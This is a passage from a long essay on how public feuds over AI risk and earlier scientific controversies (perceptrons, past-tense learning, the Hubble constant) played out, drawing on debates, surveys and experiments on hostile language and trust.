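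### Who volunteers

Structured discussion clarified the AI risk dispute more than the public exchanges have. Participants had to state the other side's case in a form that side would accept, whereas Kahneman complains that critics in ordinary controversies attack the weakest argument in a caricature. They also had to put numbers on their claims, which showed them that growth, testing laws and clever apps were irrelevant to their disagreement. The discussion did little to bring their estimates together, but it may be unreasonable to expect that, since participants heard two months of arguments and got hardly any new evidence about what AI will do this century.

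It is much less clear that famous opponents would learn as much. The organisers chose people who were collaborative as well as opposed, used pseudonyms in the published report, and stepped in when the discussion became combative. Most of the sceptics were also generalists who distrusted long theoretical arguments. LeCun's scepticism is different, because he has spent his career building these systems and has his own idea of how to make them safe. So the two sides in the study disagreed about as much as he and Hinton do, but for different reasons.

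The other evidence about volunteers has the same bias. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration answered the survey by Isch and colleagues, who suspect that scholars are especially reluctant to join a collaboration if they doubt their theories would survive a test. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting a theory's less prominent supporters when its leading ones refuse. Survey participants also recommended involving junior researchers, who have less to defend.

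Leading researchers do sometimes refuse to collaborate with their opponents. When two people Kahneman had considered friends wrote an aggressive comment on his work, he proposed a collaboration, and they turned him down. One of them thought a controversy would be more interesting. Kahneman wrote a snide reply, but changed his mind the day before it was due and persuaded them to write a joint piece on where they agreed and disagreed. They ended on civil terms.

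## What do audiences and other researchers take away?

Few people who follow the AI disputes will see opponents spend eight weeks on each other's arguments. Most see a debate, an interview or a run of angry posts. These can change people's opinions, their trust in the speakers, and their idea of what AI researchers in general believe. Any of the three can change without the others.

### The audience that voted twice

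At a Munk Debate on 22 June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Audiences in this Canadian series vote before and after each debate, and the side that gains votes wins. Support for the resolution fell from 67 to 64 per cent, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

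Six days later Munk Debates (2023) wrote that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the votes can't show that. If the same people voted both times, anywhere from 3 to 69 per cent of them changed sides. Out of 100 voters, the total would be three if three moved from yes to no and nobody moved the other way, and 69 if 36 of the 67 supporters moved to no while all 33 opponents moved to yes.

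It isn't clear that the same people voted both times. Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email, and nobody knows how many people replied. If half of the opponents but only 44 per cent of the supporters answered the email, the result would have been 64 to 36 even if nobody had changed their mind. Before the debate, 92 per cent of the audience had said they were prepared to change their minds.

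Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, had expected them to win easily. He thought LeCun and Mitchell had much weaker arguments but used familiar rules of thumb, such as that people have always been afraid of technology. He also guessed that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the danger made LeCun look moderate by comparison. Bengio corrected the post in the comments because it gave his 10 to 50 per cent as the chance of an existential catastrophe, when the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

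Another commenter who watched the same debate thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points, but moved towards Bengio anyway, mostly because they had heard nothing new from the other side. The commenter also admired LeCun's "audacious concrete prediction" that language models would soon be obsolete, which hasn't come true three and a half years later. Both viewers were paying close attention, but they disagreed about who had argued better.

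*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) offers better evidence about what wins a debate. It covers 108 debates held by the American series Intelligence Squared between 2006 and 2015. Audiences there also vote twice, though they may say they are undecided. In 30 per cent of the debates, the two sides' changes in support differed by less than 10 points, so the Munk result, with a difference of 6, was close but not unusual.

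Zhang and colleagues looked for words that a debater introduced in the open discussion and the opponents then used at least twice. Winners took up more of their opponents' words than losers did, usually to dispute what they had said. A statistical model using only such patterns picked the winner at best 65 per cent of the time in the 105 debates that didn't end in a tie, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. So audiences seem to favour debaters who answer the other side, though the advantage is modest and good debaters may just do everything better.

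A comment on von Wendt's post describes a missed chance of this kind. Mitchell said that a superintelligent AI would obviously not misinterpret people's goals, and the audience apparently didn't hear the reply that Hinton now gives, that such an AI might understand those goals and not care. The commenter thought Bengio or Tegmark should have given that reply.

Content matters as well as style. *Winning on the Merits* (2017), which covers 118 debates from the same American series, used both to predict the results. But neither study could check whether the winning side was right, and nobody can check that for a question like extinction.

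### An evening with one side

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's estimates, before and after the event, of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies go on largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times.

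The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median jumped from 50 to 70, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the middle person had only to cross into the next one. Fifty-four of the 89 didn't move at all. The less people had heard about the risk beforehand, the more likely they were to raise their estimates:

| Heard about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
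|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave much the same estimates as newcomers. Afterwards the newcomers were more worried than the well-informed people, and the newcomers' confidence had also risen the most. Soares could say that the evening taught newcomers what the others already knew, but the similar starting estimates count against that. If well-informed people are a guide to where newcomers will end up once they have heard more, these newcomers overshot. The evidence is thin, since there were only ten experts, they were self-described, and only two of them changed their estimates.

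Soares also co-authored this study of his own talk, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Kestin and Soares compare the audience with 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, with a median of 5 per cent and an average of 16.2. Some of the gap between the two groups comes from the wording, because only the Harvard question asked people to assume that nobody would interfere with the companies.

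The two events suggest that opinion moves more when people hear mainly one speaker's case than when they watch famous opponents rebut each other. But the audiences, questions and years all differed, so the comparison is weak evidence.

### What rudeness costs

LeCun has called Amodei "deluded" and the effective altruism movement "super toxic". *Hot topics in science communication* (König and Jucks, 2019) tested how people respond to language like this. Participants followed a debate about a scientific question in which a speaker was either neutral, referring for example to "a series of methodological mistakes", or aggressive, calling the mistakes "really dumb". They rated the aggressive speaker as less competent, sincere, credible and likeable.

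Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues (2021), in *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, made an even smaller change. They gave 222 German student teachers a newspaper article about two scientists arguing over a fictional vocabulary program called PAVLOV. Both versions of the article contained the same arguments, but a scientist who "replied" in the neutral version "retorted aggressively" in the hostile one. Readers then rated the two scientists together on a scale from 1 to 7.

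| Average rating | Neutral article | Hostile article | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 5.06 | 4.79 | 0.27 |
| Integrity | 4.76 | 4.05 | 0.65 |
| Goodwill towards others | 4.77 | 4.05 | 0.76 |
| "The conflict is personal" | 2.45 | 4.19 | 0.97 |

The effect size d is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Changing a few verbs and adverbs produced a d of 0.76, which means the average reader of the neutral article credited the scientists with more goodwill than about 78 per cent of the readers of the hostile one.

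Hostility made little difference to readers' support for using the program, which averaged 63.0 out of 100 in the neutral group and 62.2 in the hostile group. So rudeness may damage scientists' reputation for honesty and goodwill without making their arguments less persuasive. Schmid and Werner (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, which reports four experiments with 3,226 Americans on social media arguments about vaccination and genetically modified food. Most of the effects of hostility on persuasion were smaller than 0.2, the smallest effect they had considered large enough to matter.

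Tkotz and colleagues cite experiments in which questioning a researcher's motives damaged that researcher's credibility as much as criticising the evidence did. In the quarrel between LeCun and Amodei, accusing the other man of self-interest may therefore damage his credibility as much as criticising his evidence would, and it takes much less work.

Even polite disagreement between scientists can lower public trust. Sedona Chinn and Sol Hart gave 1,995 Americans news stories in which scientists agreed, disagreed civilly or insulted each other (one insult was "idiot authors"). According to Van Witsen's summary in *Scientists behaving badly*, trust in the scientists was highest when they agreed, lower when they disagreed civilly and lowest when they were rude. Trust in science as a whole was lower with either kind of disagreement, but rudeness made it no worse. Van Witsen's conclusion that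 uncivil disagreement erodes trust in science omits that civil disagreement eroded it just as much.

A fall in trust isn't always bad, because people who trusted scientists blindly may have trusted them too much. It becomes a problem if readers conclude that neither side knows anything. All these experiments also exposed readers only once to people they had mostly never heard of. Someone who has followed LeCun for years already has an opinion of his manners, and may even enjoy them.

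### What researchers think their colleagues think

Researchers can also misjudge one another. In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022) asked specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language, whether they agreed with a list of contested statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. The results come from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5 per cent of those eligible.

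| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 31–38% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |

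The gap on scaling was the largest in the survey, but it could just reflect ignorance. People who have no idea what their colleagues think will tend to guess near half, and their average will look like a mistaken belief. For the same reason, the very accurate guess about whether models can understand language may be luck, because the true answer was near half.

The researchers thought the scaling view was more popular than the view that linguistic structure is necessary, when the reverse was true by a wide margin. If they had simply had no idea what their colleagues believed, they would have given the same guess for every statement. About half also agreed that some important problems would need machinery designed by experts, which in the survey included symbolic systems, and they underestimated how many colleagues shared that view. On that point, Marcus, whom the public quarrel often presented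 as an outsider attacking the field, was close to half of these specialists.

Respondents who were more confident did not guess more accurately. Those who said they were completely confident were off by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

No study has shown that the feuds caused this misjudgement. Michael and colleagues suspect that popular discussion of scaling did not reflect what the field believed, but that discussion included the launches of large models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which drew plenty of attention on their own. The sample also leans heavily towards people who use Twitter, where 37 per cent of respondents had heard of the survey. This is less of a weakness for studying the feuds, whose audience was also on Twitter, than for learning what the whole field believes. About a fifth of the respondents rarely or never used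 Twitter for research, and comparing their guesses with everyone else's would be a simple first check.

Most AI researchers apparently still doubt that scaling is enough. The more recent AAAI survey that Marcus cites found similar doubts, though about AGI rather than language problems. The majority could be wrong, since today's models, built with a good deal of extra training as well as scale, solve many language problems that researchers in 2022 might have thought needed linguistic structure.

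In the 2023 survey, researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 5 per cent, while the famous estimates run from LeCun's zero to Yudkowsky's near-certainty. The survey's average was more than three times its median, so a minority must have given much higher figures than the rest. A newcomer who knew only the famous positions would find it hard to guess the typical researcher's estimate.

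### Choosing evidence by camp

Field complained in 2025 that online argument about existential risk was becoming "tribal". The experiments on hostile language offer little support for the idea that rudeness alone causes this. Tkotz and colleagues expected the hostile article to make readers' opinions more extreme and more confident, but it did neither. Their readers, however, had no side to begin with. People who already belong to a camp have a different problem, which is choosing whom to believe when two pieces of evidence conflict. They faced this problem with the Riemann proof in November 2026.

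When Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November, doubt was sensible, because people claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a different claimed proof, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

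The difference was that other people could check Alpöge's proof mechanically. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the checks had to answer:

- Does the formal statement in the code mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects each step?

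The organisations behind Lean and mathlib ran these checks and announced on 21 November that they had full confidence in the proof.

On the day of the announcement, a woman who said she was a physics graduate student claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that two days after the Lean organisations had confirmed the proof, she wrote that the code "does not prove Riemann" and linked to a paper of her own. Four accounts, with between 170,000 and 264,000 followers each, retweeted one of her posts. The prediction market Polymarket also mentioned her doubts, and Singal thinks this may have moved the odds a little.

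Suppose a careful person gave the proof a 1 per cent chance of being correct on 20 November. Suppose also that the Lean organisations would almost always confirm a correct proof and would wrongly confirm a bad one once in 10,000 times. After their announcement, that person should think the proof 99 per cent likely to be correct. The claim of a flaw hardly changes this, because someone on social media will make that claim about any famous proof, correct or not. The numbers are made up, but with any reasonable ones the Lean check would be much stronger evidence than the claim. Anyone who sided with the student on 23 November gave her word more weight than a check that others could repeat on their own computers.

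Singal blames AI sceptics who are sure that the companies exaggerate everything. That is plausible, but it is his impression, and he uses Claude daily and says he has little sympathy with these people. A retweet also doesn't show that somebody believed the post, and nobody has counted how many of the followers believed it.

Singal also writes that Marcus took the student's side and helped to spread her claims. However, Marcus's article of 22 November reports the proof's success in its title and doesn't rely on her. In it, he complains that many readers on the other side seemed to believe, wrongly, that AI had solved the problem alone. So people in both camps held false beliefs about the same event that week, and each belief suited the camp that held it.

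Some of the reaction also came from misunderstanding. On 22 November the astrophysicist and science communicator Angela Collier joked online about somebody who wants credit for a 250,000-page proof, adding "so you cannot check it". sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, objected that the joke only works if this is true, and it isn't. For most of history, mathematicians have checked a proof by understanding it. Lean is meant to separate the two, so that a computer can establish that an argument is valid before anyone knows why it works. Someone unfamiliar with that idea would reasonably assume that if nobody understands a proof, nobody has checked it.

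### The case for arguing in public

Some of the same studies can be used to defend the feuds. Readers of Tkotz and colleagues' hostile article thought worse of the two scientists, but they were as likely as the other readers to notice that the scientists relied on different research, were talking about different effects of the program and had different goals. The Harvard newcomers also heard a case they had barely encountered before, along with several objections to it.

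Public argument can also show a field which questions remain unsettled. Michael and colleagues found that NLP researchers were fairly evenly divided on whether AGI should be a priority for them, with 58 per cent in favour, and that they knew they were divided. Michael and colleagues thought this knowledge useful because people who know that a premise is disputed will argue for it instead of taking it for granted. Years of loud disagreement presumably helped researchers recognise the division, though they badly misjudged their colleagues' views on scaling, which had been debated just as loudly.

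Conflict may not be needed to get people's attention. Chinn and Hart found, contrary to their expectation, that readers paid more attention to stories about agreement than to stories about disagreement. But participants in an experiment read what the experimenter gives them, and people scrolling through a feed may choose differently.

The faults that critics publicise are often real, and companies have reason to keep quiet about them. But Samuel Bowman of New York University, who also worked on the survey, argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers annoyed by hype have played down their field's successes and made misleading or false claims about what the best systems can't do. He worries that this damages the credibility they need when they warn about current harms, such as biased systems that screen job applicants, and leaves people less prepared for larger effects later.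 Even an accurate list of errors can mislead. A reader who saw only Marcus's list of GPT-2's failures, and not GPT-3's results on the same problems, would think that language models can't solve them.

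## How did earlier quarrels over neural networks end?

Researchers were reading too much into lists of a network's failures long before GPT-2. One such misreading came out of a 1960s quarrel over the perceptron, an early neural network, and lasted more than fifteen years. Another quarrel began in 1986 over whether a network could learn English verbs. Marcus did his doctorate on that subject under Steven Pinker, one of the networks' main critics.

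### Rosenblatt's machine

In July 1958 the US Navy's research office and Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. It existed only as a simulation on an ordinary computer. Rosenblatt showed it 100 squares, each on the left or the right of its field of view, and it identified the correct side 97 times. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

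Olazaran's thesis *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), based partly on interviews with the people involved, explains that the demonstration did not require the perceptron to recognize shapes. The perceptron judged two figures alike if they overlapped enough in its field of view, so it could not have told squares from triangles if Rosenblatt had scattered them across the field.

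Rosenblatt knew that perceptrons had limits. In 1962 he published a list of fifteen unsolved problems with them, including how to separate a figure from its background, and he complained that the press had covered the perceptron's launch like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But he had also written in 1959 that the machine was capable of "original ideas", so his critics had some reason to accuse him of exaggerating. Journalists later hyped one of those critics too. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a leader of the rival symbolic school of AI, as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though Minsky denied saying it.

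Minsky and Rosenblatt had gone to high school together, and people who saw them argue at conferences around 1960 remembered their arguments as "great spectator sport". Some of the arguing was productive. Rosenblatt claimed that if some setting of the weights could do a task, his training procedure would find one in a finite number of steps. Minsky didn't believe this at first, but it turned out to be a theorem. He then began to wonder which tasks no setting of the weights could do.

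### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

The simplest such task has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The machine should fire if exactly one of them is 1, a rule that logicians call exclusive-or. A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total is greater than a threshold t. Call the weights a and b. Each of the four possible cases then puts a condition on the numbers:

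| Inputs | Should it fire? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | No | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 and 0 | Yes | a > t |
| 0 and 1 | Yes | b > t |
| 1 and 1 | No | a + b ≤ t |

The second and third conditions together make a + b greater than 2t. The first requires t to be at least 0, so 2t is at least t. So a + b must be greater than t, which the last condition rules out. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

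Adding one more unit solves the problem. This unit has input weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are 1, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives both inputs directly, with weights of 1, and has a threshold of 0.5. Its totals in the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so it fires only when exactly one input is 1.

Specialists understood the limits of single-layer networks years before anyone blamed those limits for ending the field. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate them and pointed out that extra layers would remove them. But nobody had a reliable way to train the units between input and output. When the output is wrong, a training procedure has to determine which earlier weights to change, and Rosenblatt's theorem covered only the last layer.

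### What the book proved

In the early 1960s Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert set out to establish exactly what perceptrons could not do. After years of work, they published *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), in which they proved much more than the exclusive-or result. In the machines they studied, each unit in a fixed first layer receives signals from some of the points in an image, and a single threshold unit adds up the first layer's outputs with adjustable weights. Exclusive-or is easy if one fixed unit receives both inputs, since that unit does the job of the extra unit described above. So they asked how much of the image a fixed unit has to cover.

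To decide whether the number of dark points in an image is odd or even (parity, which with two points is exclusive-or), at least one fixed unit has to cover the entire image. To decide whether a figure is all in one piece (connectedness), at least one unit has to cover a number of points that grows with the image and reaches many hundreds for an image of 100 by 100. The design's appeal was that many small units could share the work, which they can't do for these tasks.

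One of the proofs has the same form as the argument about exclusive-or. Suppose every fixed unit covers only a small patch, and take a long figure that is in two pieces. A change at the left end or a different change at the right end would join the pieces, but both changes together would leave the figure in two pieces. Let S be the machine's total for the original figure, and let the changes add p and q. No unit covers both ends, so both changes together add p + q. To classify all four figures correctly with a threshold t, the machine must satisfy S ≤ t, S + p > t, S + q > t and S + p + q ≤ t. The first two conditions make p positive, so S + p + q is greater than S + q and therefore greater than t, which contradicts the last condition.

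Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd number of dots, and the cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, that readers could hardly tell apart. This is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of human sight, which was what Rosenblatt wanted, but a weaker defence of it as engineering, because an ordinary computer can do both tasks with a short program.

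Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the single layer as the finished structure, when enthusiasts had seen it as a "temporary handhold". Minsky and Papert had said little about networks with more trainable layers. They gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but they called the question an important research problem and allowed that somebody might find a powerful theorem about training such networks. Readers nevertheless took the book to have proved that neural networks in general were a dead end.

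### Did the book end the funding?

Neural network research was already faltering before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, though popular accounts blame the book for the loss of funding. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, which had tried and failed to train networks with several adjustable layers, had largely given up by 1965 or 1966. It applied its training rule to other problems, and the rule was later used in telephone modems and echo cancellers. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran short of money and ideas at about the same time, hired one of Minsky's students, and began building a robot based on symbolic principles.

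Rosenblatt was still planning a perceptron that could see, hear and name a mouse when he died in a boating accident in 1971. His income had fallen, but witnesses disagree about when and why. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Navy's research office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums "well before" the book. A Cornell colleague blamed the Mansfield Amendment rather than the book. The amendment, a rule in the defence budget for 1970, tied research money to military needs.

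This is a stronger defense of the book than of the feud, because Minsky had been making his case in public since the late 1950s, and Olazaran thinks it was already hurting the field by the mid-1960s. Minsky told him that perceptron researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", and that this was when he and Papert began work on their theory. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research and that he and Minsky had thought money was being wasted on misleading applications. But Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Navy, doubted that more money would have achieved much with the electronics of the day.

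Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the strong reading of *Perceptrons* won because symbolic AI was establishing itself and needed to look like the only serious approach. A detail in his earlier thesis supports this. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their own hypothesis. Neural networks were not a competitor partly because people believed that Minsky and Papert had refuted them, so a misreading of the book had become evidence for a theory that the book did not test.

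Olazaran holds that the winning side of a scientific controversy does not win because its case was technically superior, but I think he goes too far in this case. Widrow's group had every reason to want to train networks with several layers and, as Widrow put it, "tried, and tried, and tried". They failed because the methods of the time were inadequate, regardless of who controlled the grants. Their failure was a good reason to expect slow progress, but not to conclude that progress was impossible.

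Minsky and Papert also described the effect of their book differently as the field's fortunes changed. In 1981, when neural networks were out of fashion, Minsky said there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those". In 1988, when neural networks were back in fashion, Papert wrote that the book had shown "something much less" than their death, and that more than half of it reported things perceptrons could do. He blamed the misreading on AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism that would explain everything, which made any limit look like a refutation. This criticism of readers is fair, but he conceded that the book had misled them by suggesting that single-layer machines were central to the subject.

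Neural networks recovered in the 1980s, when back-propagation gave researchers a practical way to train the layers between input and output. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the 1986 work that did most to revive the field, reported a network that learnt exclusive-or in 2,232 rounds of training, about 558 for each of the four cases. Papert found this unimpressively slow. But a single unit cannot compute exclusive-or, and he and Minsky had guessed that networks of this kind would be sterile. Their theorems are still correct, but they don't cover today's networks, which have many trainable layers.

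Léon Bottou, a deep learning researcher who wrote the foreword to the 2017 reissue of *Perceptrons*, thinks that whether the book killed perceptron research is "the wrong question". He would rather know what Minsky and Papert understood that neural network researchers have missed ever since. Anyone who rereads the book with his question in mind will probably get more out of it than its first readers, most of whom seem to have wanted a verdict on perceptrons.

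### A network learns to say "walked"

*Parallel Distributed Processing* also started the quarrel about verbs. English-speaking children often say "came" correctly, then go through a stage of saying "comed", and then return to "came". They can also form the past tense of a word they have never heard, turning the invented verb "wug" into "wugged". Many linguists took this as evidence that children learn a rule, "add -ed", and apply it too widely until they have memorised the exceptions. David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network without this rule, trained it on 506 verbs, and reported that it went through the same stages.

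*Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) shows that Rumelhart and McClelland's network was, in modern terms, a single layer of adjustable weights trained with Rosenblatt's old procedure. The network had a fixed number of inputs, but words vary in length, so Rumelhart and McClelland represented each word as a set of overlapping three-sound pieces. For example, "cat" becomes *(start)-k-a*, *k-a-t* and *a-t-(end)*.

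Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long list of faults. They estimated that the network preferred the right past tense for only about 67 per cent of verbs. It produced blends such as "ated", which children hardly ever say, and turned "ping" into "pang". Because it broke words into three-sound pieces, it treated "slit" and "silt" as completely unrelated. It also could not distinguish *algal* ("straight") from *algalgal* ("ramrod straight") in the Australian language Oykangand, because both words break into the same set of pieces. The childlike stages appeared only because Rumelhart and McClelland had changed the training, starting with irregular verbs and then adding a flood of regular ones. Pinker and Prince cited evidence that the mix of verbs children hear doesn't change in that way.

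Pinker and Prince proposed that people use two systems, a rule for regular verbs and a memory for irregular ones. They also suggested that many of their objections would apply to any neural network. According to Kirov and Cotterell, many linguists and cognitive scientists were still dismissing networks thirty years later because of this critique. So readers made much the same mistake as they had with *Perceptrons*, though Pinker and Prince had encouraged it more openly.

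Pinker and Prince, by contrast, had also said which words the network got wrong and what a better one should do. Researchers built more than a dozen further models in the 1990s, but most of them made the problem easier, for example by using only invented words of three syllables. One German model from 1995 combined a network with a separate memory for irregular verbs, much as Pinker and Prince might have advised, but it still could not learn the participle of *sein*, "to be". The design that finally did well came from machine translation engineers who were not trying to answer Pinker.

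### The 1988 objections, thirty years later

Kirov and Cotterell tried that design on 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept some back for testing. The network reads a verb one sound at a time and then writes its past tense the same way, so it needs no three-sound pieces. It starts with no knowledge of English sounds.

| Objection in 1988 | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Only about 67 per cent of verbs correct | 99.8 per cent of the training verbs and 95.1 per cent of new ones |
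| Blends such as "ated" | None |
| Confuses some words and misses the likeness of others | Solved, because the network reads sounds in order |
| Needs a separate network for each form of the verb | One network learnt four forms, and learnt the past tense faster for it |
| Childlike stages came from changing the training | With fixed training, single verbs wavered between right and wrong, but there was no overall dip |
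| Cannot tell "write" (wrote) from "right" (righted) | Unsolved, as it was for the rule system Pinker and Prince proposed |
| Could learn patterns found in no language, such as reversing every word | Probably still true |

Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman, who also worked with networks, had predicted this wavering in 1991. They argued that children don't get worse at all irregular verbs at once, but go back and forth on each one separately. The new network did this with "cling", giving "clinged", "clung" and "cling" at different points before settling on "clung".

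The comparison with rules is closer than Kirov and Cotterell's enthusiasm suggests. They tested a program that learns explicit rules from examples, and it got 94.5 per cent of the new verbs right, only two or three verbs behind the network out of about 400. The program was perfect on new regular verbs, while the network got 98.9 per cent right and made a few errors that no English speaker would make, such as "traud" for "tried". But the program got every irregular verb wrong, including those it had trained on, while the network learnt nearly all of the irregular verbs it trained on. When the network failed on a new irregular verb, it produced something like "throwed", which a person who had never heard "threw" would probably say.

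They also compared both systems with 24 people who had invented past tenses for made-up verbs such as "rife". A correlation of 1 means a system ranked the answers exactly as people did. For regular answers like "rifed", the network's correlation was 0.48 and the rule program's was 0.35. For irregular answers like "rofe", the correlations were 0.45 and 0.36. With only 58 regular and 74 irregular items, these gaps could easily be chance.

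The claim that networks could not learn the past tense has been refuted, and Pinker and Prince deserve some credit for how precisely that was done. Later researchers used their list to decide what to measure, and a paper written against them still uses it as a checklist. Minsky and Papert's guess about extra layers left nothing comparable, because they never said which task a trained network with several layers would fail. Marcus has made both specific and vague criticisms. His 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, includes a table of past-tense networks that Kirov and Cotterell adapted for their survey, and his later essays mix lists of failures that anyone can rerun with broad claims that deep learning is hitting a wall.

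The quarrel over whether people use one system or two to produce regular and irregular verb forms is still open. In *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2002, Pinker and Michael Ullman still argued that people build regular forms by rule and look up irregular ones in memory, while McClelland and Karalyn Patterson argued that a single system could produce both. Some studies of people who had trouble with only one kind of verb supported Pinker, but other researchers disputed them. Kirov and Cotterell could not tell whether their own network had developed two separate routes, because they could not read its internal workings. They also declined to argue about whether it "used rules", since they would call any system that picks up regular patterns rule-governed. That broad definition ends the argument in the same way as Marcus and Bengio's broad terms did.

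Researchers can still test the question about the two routes, at least in a machine, because they now have tools for finding symbolic structure inside trained networks. They could look for a part of a past-tense network that handles only regular verbs, disable it, and check whether the network still produces "went" but no longer produces "wugged".

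## How have long feuds in other sciences ended?

The quarrel over verbs has lasted partly because the two sides never agreed on what would count as using a rule. Astronomers spent the 1970s and 1980s on a quarrel that had no such problem, because it was about the value of a single number. Distant galaxies are moving away from ours, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes about twice as fast:

speed = H₀ × distance.

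Astronomers state H₀, the Hubble constant, in kilometres per second per megaparsec. A megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years. If H₀ is 70, a galaxy 100 megaparsecs away recedes at 7,000 kilometres per second.

### Fifty or a hundred

The speed is easy to measure, because a receding galaxy's light arrives with its wavelengths stretched. Distances are much harder, and astronomers work them out in steps. They measure the distances of nearby stars by parallax, the slight shift in a star's position as the Earth circles the Sun. They use those stars to calibrate cepheids, pulsating stars whose true brightness can be worked out from the period of their pulses. Comparing a cepheid's true brightness with its apparent brightness gives its distance. For galaxies too far away for single cepheids to be seen, astronomers use other features, such as a galaxy's brightest stars or its largest clouds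 of glowing gas. An error at one step carries over to all the later ones. Astronomers who underestimate every galaxy's distance by half will get a constant twice as large as it should be.

Allan Sandage and Gustav Tammann published papers between 1974 and 1982 that put the Hubble constant between 50 and 57, usually with an error of ±7 or less. Gérard de Vaucouleurs replied between 1978 and 1986 with values from 90 to 110. Tully, who was measuring the constant at the time, gives this history in *The Hubble Constant* (2023). *Challenges for ΛCDM* (2021) gives slightly narrower ranges, 50 to 55 and 90 to 100. In both accounts, neither camp allowed for the actual value, which is near 70.

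Each side had good reasons. The inverse of the constant gives a rough age for the universe. With a constant of 50, an empty universe would be about 19 billion years old, and with 100 it would be under 10 billion. Astronomers then thought the oldest stars were about 16 billion years old, which favored the lower constant, since a universe can't be younger than its stars. Sandage and Tammann's side also argued, in *The evidence for the long distance scale* (1996), that their rivals had neglected selection bias. A telescope picks up only the brighter galaxies in a distant population, and an astronomer who takes them for average ones will underestimate their distance and get too high a constant. De Vaucouleurs combined many yardsticks, which should have made him less dependent on any one. According to *The Unsettled Number* (2023), almost all of the dispute came from the choice of yardsticks beyond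 the first few steps.

Some astronomers' estimates of the Hubble constant fell between the two sides' values all along. In 1977 Tully and Richard Fisher got 75 to 80 using their finding that brighter spiral galaxies spin faster. But Marc Aaronson and his colleagues then used the same relation and got 90 to 95, so a bystander had no obvious reason to trust the middle values.

### What ended it

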